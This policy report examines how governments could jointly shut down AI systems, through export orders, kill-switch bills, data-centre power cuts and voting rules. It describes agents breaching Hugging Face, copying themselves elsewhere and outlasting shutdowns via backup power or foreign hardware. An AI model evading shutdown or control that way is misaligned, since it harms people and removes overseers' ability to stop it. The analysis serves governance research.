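- If it is any access to the running model, the legal basis is weakest, because the department has not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export.

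Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best reply is that users can distill a model, copying some of its ability by training another model on its answers to many questions. But the regulations do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more. In January 2026, the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote access under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

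An American legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June after its Canadian staff lost access. The department lifted the controls a week later, but Rasser still described the law as unsettled in late July. The legal doubts did not slow the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed despite objecting publicly. A questionable power may therefore be enough for an emergency lasting days if the company cooperates, but a halt lasting years would have to survive in court.

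### How far the order went

Anthropic could carry out the order quickly because it hosted the models, directly or through a few American cloud providers, and could cut off every user. If it had refused, the government could have fined or prosecuted it, but the Commerce Department had no direct way to shut off the models. The order also would not have stopped a model that had copied itself to other computers.

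The order also did not stop Anthropic from running the models internally with American staff or from training better ones, since export law gives no clear power over purely domestic use. Every other developer's models kept running. If Anthropic's tests are right, a user who lost access to Fable 5 could have obtained the same exploit from one of Anthropic's older models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or from the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

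Allied governments had no say in the order, and some of their institutions lost access. Leaders at that month's G7 summit reportedly discussed a channel for restoring access to trusted partners, according to Chavez (2026) in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*. The United States had stopped two hosted models without its allies' help, but it had not tested whether they would help it stop anything else.

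### Who may order a stop

Governments would need comparable powers to order a shutdown together, but their current powers are very different. No American statute clearly lets a federal official order a developer to stop serving American customers. The Communications Act lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" during a war or the threat of one, but no court has decided whether a data centre is such a facility.

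The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would fill part of the gap by letting the secretary of homeland security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026. It was still in committee in late November, when Lieu was urging Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

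A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company that just meets the bill's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology, the maximum would be about 15 times its daily revenue from that technology.

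The bill would not have authorised the June order. It requires an incident to have occurred and excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which is how Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak. It also covers a company only if it earned the $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes any model in its first months, and Fable 5 was three days old. The secretary could correct this by rule, because the bill allows the department to update the definitions.

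California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives no official the power to order a shutdown, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in the state. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Congress may also limit what states can add. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred new state requirements on audits and incident reports when it was introduced, but that one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

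The European Commission has a clearer power than any American official. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Before making a request, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. It can also evaluate the model. These procedures suit a dispute that lasts weeks or months, and the act sets no emergency timetable for them. The power covers only the European market, so a provider could comply by blocking users in the EU while keeping the model running for everyone else.

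The United Kingdom has no law designed to stop an AI model. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot order changes. In a serious emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 that prohibit activities or requisition property. These regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

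China's regulators can act more directly. Under rules issued in 2023, many developers must pass a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. They can also have foreign services blocked. The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary restrictions on communications in a region during a major security incident. The government had already cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots in 2009, so there is little doubt that it is willing to use broad measures.

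### Models inside the laboratory

Most of these powers apply when a company offers a model to others. The June order concerned supply to foreigners, and the Chinese rules concern services to the public. The EU's act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A system that misbehaves inside its developer's laboratory may fall outside all of these powers.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agent's hacking ability internally, and the agent used an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines such testing as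 taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left, but the model was still unreleased.

Developers have the practical means to stop AI they are already running. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system of the same name that tracks the models running on the company's research computers. OpenAI says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Output also stops if the system itself fails, so an attacker could not keep a model running just by disabling the system.

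The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to act. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for checking alarms, that decision could take about 50 times as long as the halt. The 35-second figure comes from the company and covers only computers that the system tracks, so it would not apply to a copy of the model on somebody else's hardware. Such a system would be valuable for a coordinated shutdown if governments could require every large developer to have one and could check that it worked. The AI Kill Switch Act would require something similar for models on the market, with audits after an order.

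### Where the hardware stands and who owns it

If a developer refuses to stop a model, or has lost control of it, a shutdown order has to go to whoever runs the computers. By the Epoch AI estimates above, the United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Five American companies owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

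The US government can try to shut down a data centre if it is on American soil or an American company owns it. Together, these data centres must hold at least 72% of the world's AI computing power. If American companies own almost none of the AI hardware in China, their share is at most about 90%. A US shutdown order that all of them obeyed would then leave about 10% to 28% of the world's AI computing power running.

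The 18% of the world's AI computing power outside the United States and China would matter in a halt on development. If the world total tripled in 2024, as it did in 2025, then the 18% share at the end of 2025 equaled what the whole world had in mid-2024. But it is scattered among many countries and owners, few of which could carry out a frontier training run alone.

Washington had influence over the International Criminal Court in The Hague because an American company, Microsoft, provided the court's email. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court, not the company, had decided to disconnect Khan. It later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned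 the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. The exact sequence is uncertain, but Chavez concludes that sanctioning one person was enough to put the whole court's email at risk, because the provider was American.

The same method could stop a particular customer's AI. The Treasury Department would sanction the customer, and American cloud companies would have to stop doing business with it, wherever the servers were. This can work within hours, but only if officials know who the customer is. It is much less suitable for an AI system that has rented computers under a false name.

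Cloud companies have tried to reassure foreign customers with "sovereign" services. European residents run one of Amazon's clouds. Microsoft has promised to contest orders to suspend its European operations, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if those operations had to stop. Google offers a cloud that customers can completely disconnect from outside networks. Chavez thinks such measures can slow an American cutoff but cannot prevent one. They would have a similar effect on a coordinated shutdown, because a site cut off from its American supplier would stop only when somebody there switched it off, probably on the orders of the local government. Europe's efforts to rely less on American suppliers would make such sites more common.

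### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 because users never had their own copies of the model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without the developer's permission. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain such a model after publication. A government can have the file removed from download sites, which makes new copies harder to find but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

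A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it to another country over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough memory to run it. If a shutdown took a day to organise, a determined operator could make about a hundred copies in that time, one after another.

Open-weight models can still be controlled to some extent because they need hardware. A large cloud company can stop a customer's open-weight model as easily as any other workload, and running millions of copies takes a great many chips. Small operations are harder to control because they could use a few servers in an office, which would be difficult to find.

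Shutdowns of hosted models may also make open-weight ones more popular. Rasser argues that unpredictable interruptions push companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. A customer who had lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days would have a reason to prefer a model that no government could withdraw. If many customers switched to such models, each American shutdown would reduce the amount of AI that the US could shut down later. A narrow restriction with known rules would drive away fewer customers than a sudden worldwide one. Rasser proposes an agency that could check a claimed danger within 72 hours and choose from a range of remedies.

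### A Chinese model in an American data centre in the Gulf

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), full of Nvidia chips exported under a US licence. A customer from a third country rents some of the chips and runs an AI agent built on a Chinese open-weight model. The agent begins to attack hospitals in Europe, and the customer does not respond when contacted.

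| Party | Lawful basis for a stop | Physical means |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Its own decision | Can end the job within seconds, if it still controls the agent |
| American owner | Its contract with the customer | Can close the account or switch off the servers within minutes, probably from abroad |
| UAE government | Authority over everything on its territory | Can order local staff to act, or send police to the site |
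| US government | Sanctions on the customer, or conditions in the chips' export licence | None of its own; depends on the owner |
| Chinese developer | At most, a claim that the customer broke the model's licence | None; can only stop publishing new copies |
| Chinese government | Authority over the developer | None |
| Governments of the victims | Criminal law at home, and requests for help to the UAE | Can have local networks block the agent's traffic |

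Only the American owner and the UAE government can reliably stop the servers, and either could do it alone. The owner would usually act first, and the US government would need to do little more than call the company, because hardly any cloud company wants a customer that attacks hospitals.

The outcome is less certain if the owner or the UAE objects. American sanctions bind American companies and their foreign branches, but most do not directly bind a subsidiary incorporated abroad. If such a subsidiary runs the site, Washington would have to press the parent company. Revoking the chips' export licence would stop further deliveries but would not turn off the chips already there. The UAE also has a promise from Washington of continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, which American officials have called "ironclad", according to Chavez. An order to close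 the site would be hard to reconcile with that promise unless the UAE agreed. If the UAE wanted the servers to stay on, it could forbid local staff to shut them down, although the owner might still be able to disable them remotely.

Stopping the servers would end this attack only if the agent had not already copied itself elsewhere. Any other computer with a copy of the model could still run it. If neither the owner nor the UAE would act, the remaining way to stop the site would be to cut its electricity, which nobody outside the UAE has the authority to order.

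## Who can cut the electricity to data centres

Every AI chip stops when it loses power, regardless of who owns it or which model it runs. But Colgan and colleagues concluded in an October 2026 white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab that American officials have no quick and lawful way to cut the power to an escaped AI system. They also examined when officials would want to cut the power and what could prevent the order from working.

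### Six responses, with the grid last

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who acts | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system from networks voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full record of the system's accounts |
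| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or is out of reach, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre landlord | Many private companies must all comply, under laws that are unsuitable or untested |
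| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system has computers outside US jurisdiction |

In the paper's main example for the last step, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The original developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware, so it cannot stop either. The paper's case for this step does not depend on a threat to civilisation, since officials facing one might quickly set the law aside.

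Colgan and colleagues think that if no company acts voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, with cutting grid power as a weak fallback. A court order could take long enough for the AI agent to move elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Officials could also lose time arguing over whether anyone has really lost control of it. Proposed kill switches do little to settle that argument because they leave unclear when a shutdown is justified, a gap Frazier criticises in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026).

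A utility might still cut the power if the White House asked it to. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, although the order's legal basis was doubtful. But Anthropic was switching off its own product. A utility would be cutting off a customer who could sue, so its lawyers would probably want a clear legal order first.

### Who operates the switch

A large data centre usually has its own substation, and the local utility can open the circuit breakers there within seconds. In an emergency, the utility normally takes instructions from a grid operator, such as PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia. Every customer on the main American grid is in only one operator's control area. Once officials know where a site is, they know which control room to call, whereas cutting its internet connections could mean calling many companies.

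The site's owner controls everything on its side of the meter. When grid power stops, whether because of a storm or a government order, batteries immediately take over and power the servers for some minutes while diesel generators start. The fuel on site typically lasts a day or two, and trucks can bring more.

Backup power can carry very large loads. It kept data centres running in the two disconnections that Colgan and colleagues cite. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres, together drawing 1,500 megawatts (MW), to switch to their own supply. A more recent loss of data-centre demand in Virginia exceeded 3,000 MW, according to *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026).

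The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) estimates that the United States has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. That is more than New York State's peak demand, though some of it belongs to factories and other businesses.

Some data centres do not rely on the grid even in normal times. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, runs a data centre on its own gas turbines. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the federal government took xAI's side in a lawsuit over the turbines in June 2026. The Defense Department called the site critical to national security and disclosed that the military had used Grok in the Iran war. No utility could switch off such a site, and the government with authority over it has a military reason to keep it running.

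To stop a site with its own power, someone must also shut down the generators and batteries, or cut off the fuel and wait. Anyone with access to that equipment could switch off the servers instead. A grid cutoff is therefore most useful against sites without full backup. These include some training centres, because a training run can resume from a saved copy after an interruption. Services that must always be available usually have more backup, so a grid cutoff is better suited to halting development than to an emergency.

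### What American emergency powers allow

American officials can act on electricity within a day when the law allows it. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary intervene in an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of power. On 17 May 2026, during a heatwave, the grid operator PJM asked for such an order, and the secretary issued it the next day. In September, PJM requested another and received it the same day, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

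These orders make data centres use their backup power. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued in May, let PJM direct data centres to run their own generators as a last resort, so that homes could keep their supply. The computers were supposed to stay on. PJM came close to using a similar authorisation on the evening of 2 July, according to the department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026).

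The secretary could try to use Section 202(c) against a rogue AI system, since the statute also mentions emergencies from "other causes". But it empowers the secretary to require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity, and an order to withhold electricity from one customer would be almost the opposite.

Another part of the act, Section 215A, may fit better because it lets the energy secretary order emergency measures after the president declares a grid security emergency. Such an emergency can include a malicious electronic attack on equipment essential to the grid. An AI system's attack on hospitals or banks alone would not qualify, but an attack on power stations might, although lawyers could dispute whether software acts maliciously.

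When supply falls short of demand, grid operators can also order utilities to disconnect customers without federal approval. This measure, called load shedding, is meant to prevent a wider collapse. The operators' authority comes from rules that protect the grid, so it does not let them disconnect a data centre that is paying its bills and drawing a steady load.

Texas has the American law closest to an off switch for data centres. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, remotely disconnect data centres and other large users when the grid is under extreme stress. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* calls this power a "so-called 'kill switch'". The law defines large users as those with a demand of at least 75 MW, according to Sidley's *How New Law Transforms Large Load Power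 Projects in Texas* (2025). That is enough to run 75,000 AI chips at about 1,000 watts each, not counting cooling, so the law covers the largest training sites but not small server rooms.

The Texas switch has three limits:

- The trigger is a shortage on the grid, so ERCOT could not use it because of what a data centre was computing.
- The disconnection duty applies only to connections made after 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
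- ERCOT can tell large users with backup generators either to reduce their demand or to run the generators, as the law firm McGuireWoods explains, so the computers may keep working.

The state's regulator has set stricter terms for one data centre, which the company Crusoe built beside a wind farm. The site must disconnect completely from the grid if ERCOT orders it to during a transmission emergency, and the wind farm must then offer all its output to the grid, according to the law firm White & Case. ERCOT must give at least an hour's notice when practicable.

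Texas is thus installing much of the equipment that an AI shutdown would need, on a grid where data centres are multiplying. By October 2025, large users had applied to connect 205 GW of demand, about 70% of it for data centres. Many of these projects may never be built, but the new rules will cover those that are. The legislature could add a dangerous AI system as a second trigger, but it would also have to extend the rules to the generators.

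### Ireland, Britain and China

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, so the country has more reason than most to control their demand. EirGrid, the state-owned grid operator, can require large users to reduce their demand when supply is short, but as in Texas, this power does not clearly extend to stopping a dangerous AI system. In December 2025, the energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity they request from the grid. The rule protects other customers from shortages but makes a grid cutoff less likely to stop the computers.

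British ministers have a broader power. In an emergency that affects fuel or electricity supplies, the Energy Act 1976 lets them prohibit the production, supply or use of electricity, so an order could cover a site's own generators. If energy supplies are not affected, ministers could instead use temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, because an attack that threatens many lives can count as an emergency under that act. But the government has shown little interest in preparing such a measure, and in September 2026 it rejected calls for an AI kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

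Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, supply almost all of China. Local governments list which users to cut off first in a shortage. During a drought in August 2022, Sichuan province ordered most of its industrial users to stop production for days. China's Electricity Law requires suppliers to provide continuous service in normal conditions, but it allows them to restrict power on lawful grounds.

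China has also cut off computers because of what they were computing. In June 2021, authorities in Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines within about two days. This is the closest precedent for an AI power cut, and it shows how fast a government can move when it directs both the regulator and the utility. China was less successful at keeping the machines off. University of Cambridge estimates put its share of global bitcoin mining at zero that July and at about a fifth by January 2022. Some miners had apparently carried on in secret or moved to other sites.

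### Hospitals and other users

A power cut at a data centre's own substation need not affect the neighbours. Smaller sites may share a supply line with homes, shops or a clinic, so cutting their power is more likely to affect others. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could host a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. The most likely targets of an emergency cut may therefore be the hardest to disconnect without affecting others.

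Cutting power to a shared data centre would shut down the AI agent along with other tenants' machines, which might hold a hospital's patient records or run an emergency dispatch system. The federal orders on backup power exempt generators serving hospitals, 911 call centres, water plants and similar facilities. An AI shutdown order could include similar exemptions, but sparing one tenant's equipment would mean disconnecting servers individually, with the operator's help.

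A regional blackout would do far more harm. In February 2021, Texas cut off millions of homes during a winter storm to save its grid, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold. Hospitals have emergency generators, and data centres usually do too, but most people who use ventilators or oxygen machines at home do not. A blackout could therefore harm thousands of households while the AI system kept running for the first day or two. Officials could justify a blackout only if they expected the system to cause mass casualties and knew that its sites had little backup.

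Disconnecting many data centres at once could also endanger the grid, because generators would suddenly be producing more power than anyone was using. If the world's AI data centres drew about 30 GW at the end of 2025, and 72% of that was in the United States, American data centres drew about 22 GW. That is roughly seven times the loss in Virginia that Owens describes, though spread over several grids. Operators would have to reduce the load in stages and turn down power stations at the same time, which would probably take hours.

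### When the sites are in several countries

Colgan and colleagues considered only American authority. If a system runs in Virginia, Dublin and London, an American order can at best stop the machines in Virginia. The Irish and British governments would have to find the sites in their own countries, use their own laws and deal with the sites' generators. Each government would face all the obstacles described in the paper, and sharing evidence between them would take additional time.

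The chance that every government cuts the power falls with each country added. If each has a 90% chance of cutting the power to its own sites within a day, independently of the others, all succeed 73% of the time with three countries and 59% with five. If each has only a 50% chance, all five succeed about 3% of the time. These figures are only a guide, because a shared cause of failure, such as doubtful evidence, would make the outcomes less independent.

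Colgan and colleagues warn that a system may also copy itself elsewhere while officials act. Disconnecting the sites one at a time would therefore be much less effective than disconnecting them all at once.

Most of continental Europe shares one grid, whose operators keep reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW of supply or demand. If several governments there cut off their data centres in the same minute, the combined loss of demand could exceed those reserves, even if each country's share would be safe on its own. The governments would have to agree on a timetable and tell the grid operators before cutting any power.

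## How several governments would decide to shut down

Before several governments could switch off data centres together, they would have to agree that there is an emergency and decide what to switch off and for how long. They have no common procedure for this. Someone could already take most of these steps today, but usually only for one country.

### From the first alarm to the restart

In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, or one every 25 seconds on average, according to a Hugging Face timeline cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). At that rate, the agents could have taken about 3,500 more actions if governments had needed a day to agree on a response.

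The developer, a cloud company or the victim would probably notice such an incident before any government did. Laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to report incidents to their own authorities, which don't have to tell anyone abroad. Several speakers proposed improvements at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

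The United States and China have agreed on one such link. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, both governments had announced a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). By mid-November, they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A government that received an alert would also want to see logs or other evidence before it shut anything down.

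The UN's scientific panel could supply evidence that isn't controlled by any single government. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In September, the panel described the Hugging Face breach about two months after it happened, which is fast enough to inform a decision to halt development but far too slow for an emergency.

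| Step | Who could act today | What governments lack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers, cloud companies, victims, intelligence agencies | A common definition of an incident and a duty to warn other countries |
| Shared evidence | The United States and China, once their channel works; the UN panel, within months | Access to each other's logs |
| Declaration of an emergency | Each government for itself; the UN Security Council for all UN members | An agreed trigger, meaning the event or decision that starts the shutdown |
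| Order | Each government under its own laws | Comparable legal powers |
| Execution | Developers, data-centre operators, utilities | A quick way to confirm that the others have complied |
| Restart | Whoever gave each order | A joint rule on when to restart and who goes first |

### Three voting rules

Suppose five governments have agreed to decide together. They could let any one of them trigger a shutdown, require a set number of votes, or require all five. If *n* governments vote independently and each votes to stop with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them vote to stop is

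*P* = Σ *C*(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* governments out of *n*.

This example assumes that five governments vote independently, each with a probability of 0.8 of voting to stop in a true emergency and 0.1 in a false alarm. If an order requires three votes, the chance of one in a true emergency is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or about 0.94. The table gives the results for every threshold.

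| Votes required | Chance of an order in a true emergency | Chance of an order in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | over 99.9% | 41% |
| Two | 99% | 8% |
| Three | 94% | 0.9% |
| Four | 74% | 0.05% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring unanimity almost rules out a mistaken shutdown, but the group would fail to act in two out of three real emergencies. If any one government can trigger the shutdown, the group would almost never miss an emergency, but it would shut down in four out of ten false alarms. Requiring three votes avoids most errors of both kinds, even though each government's judgment is no better than before.

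The best threshold also depends on how common false alarms are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose only 5 alarms in 100 are genuine. The any-one rule would then lead to about 44 shutdowns per 100 alarms, 39 of them mistaken. The three-vote rule would lead to between five and six, about one of them mistaken.

On these figures, three votes is the best threshold if missing an emergency is between about 0.75 and 27 times as bad as a mistaken shutdown. Above 27 times, two votes is better. Letting any one government order a shutdown is best only if missing an emergency is nearly 1,000 times as bad. A catastrophe that killed millions could easily be that much worse than losing one chatbot for a few hours, though perhaps not that much worse than losing all data centres for weeks.

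After the vote, the governments still have to carry out the order. If each complies with probability 0.9, all five comply only 59% of the time, as with the power cuts discussed above. Under the three-vote rule, the chance that a true emergency leads to a complete shutdown is therefore 0.94 × 0.59, or about 56%.

Governments that lost the vote may be less willing to comply. If three governments voted for the shutdown and each has a 90% chance of complying, and two voted against it and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all five comply is about 18%, assuming they act independently. Unanimity has an advantage here because every government has already consented. A majority rule works best when the shutdown doesn't depend on the governments that voted against it.

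With fewer governments involved, it would be easier both to vote for a shutdown and to carry it out. If only the United States and China had to agree, as on the US–China executive council that MIRI researchers have proposed, they would order a stop in 64% of true emergencies and 1% of false alarms. Both would then comply 81% of the time. A two-country arrangement would suit a halt on large training runs, but it could miss a rogue system running in another country.

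### When the votes are not independent

The calculation assumes that the governments' mistakes are independent. In practice, several governments might rely on the same intelligence agency, the same company's logs or the same expert report. If all five followed one report, every voting rule would lead to a shutdown in 80% of true emergencies and 10% of false alarms.

Even partial dependence makes the three-vote rule less reliable. If the governments all follow one report half the time and judge independently the other half, they order a shutdown in about 5% of false alarms, six times as often as when they always judge independently. They also order one in fewer true emergencies, 87% instead of 94%.

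The dispute over Iraq's weapons shows how several governments can rely on the same bad source. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Much of this came from one informant of German intelligence, who later admitted making it up. Several countries had repeated the claim, but treating each as separate confirmation would have meant counting the same source several times. A shutdown agreement could reduce this danger by asking each government to state where its evidence came from and by having at least two teams examine the logs separately.

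Because their interests conflict, a government whose companies lead in AI may vote against every shutdown, while one whose companies are behind may vote for all of them. The three-vote rule still works with one such member. If one government always votes to stop, the group shuts down in 97% of true emergencies and 5% of false alarms. If one always votes against, the figures are 82% and 0.4%. But a single government can block every shutdown under unanimity by always refusing, or turn every false alarm into a shutdown under the any-one rule by always voting to stop.

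Alliances would weaken even a majority rule. If three of the five governments always voted with Washington, a three-vote rule would in effect let Washington decide alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

The 41% false-alarm rate is an example of a more general problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose that twenty countries are each able to cool the earth by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Even if all twenty mean well, the result depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too high.

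In the paper's model, an action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* parties sees that value plus a random error. If *V* is negative and each party has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the action's net harm equals one standard deviation of the errors. Each party then mistakes it for beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party acts is about 50% with four parties and 82% with ten. Giving more well-meaning governments the power to trigger a shutdown would therefore make a mistaken shutdown more likely.

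Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the same problem in reverse. When everyone must agree, the party with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and a good proposal is more likely to fail as the number of parties grows. A coordinated shutdown can have both problems, since an anxious government could start it alone if the rules let any one member do so, and a reluctant government could ruin it by leaving its data centres on.

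The paper considers three remedies. The parties can share their evidence and reasoning, although they may still disagree afterwards. They can each demand stronger evidence before acting alone, because a party that is alone in favour has probably overestimated the benefits. Or they can agree to follow a group decision, such as a majority vote, whatever they privately believe. In the paper's simulations with five parties, majority voting comes close to the best possible result.

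Even the any-one rule could be tolerable if governments demanded stronger evidence. Suppose each government raised its standard until it voted to stop in only 50% of true emergencies and 2% of false alarms. At least one would still vote to stop in 97% of true emergencies, but in only about 10% of false alarms. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that people who allow for their own fallibility suffer less from the curse. But every government would have to be modest about its own judgement at the same time, which is hard to check from outside.

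Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. One simple rule would limit the vote to those able to act, which here means the holders of chips, fabs and data centres. But that would exclude countries that had chosen not to build frontier AI because they thought it dangerous, so the voters would lean towards keeping it running. It would also exclude nearly everyone whom a rogue system might harm. Votes could carry different weights, as they do in the International Energy Agency, a group of oil-importing countries. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that a country determined to ignore an unfavourable result may not deserve a vote.

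The main objection is that dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right when the majority was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as a reason to welcome unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues mention one such case, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, but they answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

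For AI shutdowns, how easily others can reverse the action matters more. The unilateralist's curse is milder when they can reverse it, and governments can restore a hosted model within hours, as the return of Fable 5 showed. This supports letting one or two governments start a brief, narrow shutdown, while requiring a larger majority for a long or worldwide one.

### The UN Security Council

The Security Council is the only existing body that could order nearly every country to shut down AI. Under the UN Charter, it can declare a threat to the peace and then require all members to interrupt economic relations and communications. The Charter doesn't mention data centres, but its list of measures is not exhaustive. The Council has also imposed general duties before. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required every state to freeze terrorists' assets.

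The UN Security Council can act within days. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council demanded a withdrawal the same day and imposed sanctions four days later.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. These five permanent members don't all have to vote in favor, because an abstention doesn't block a resolution. If each had an independent 10% chance of vetoing a shutdown in a true emergency, the chance of no veto would be 59%.

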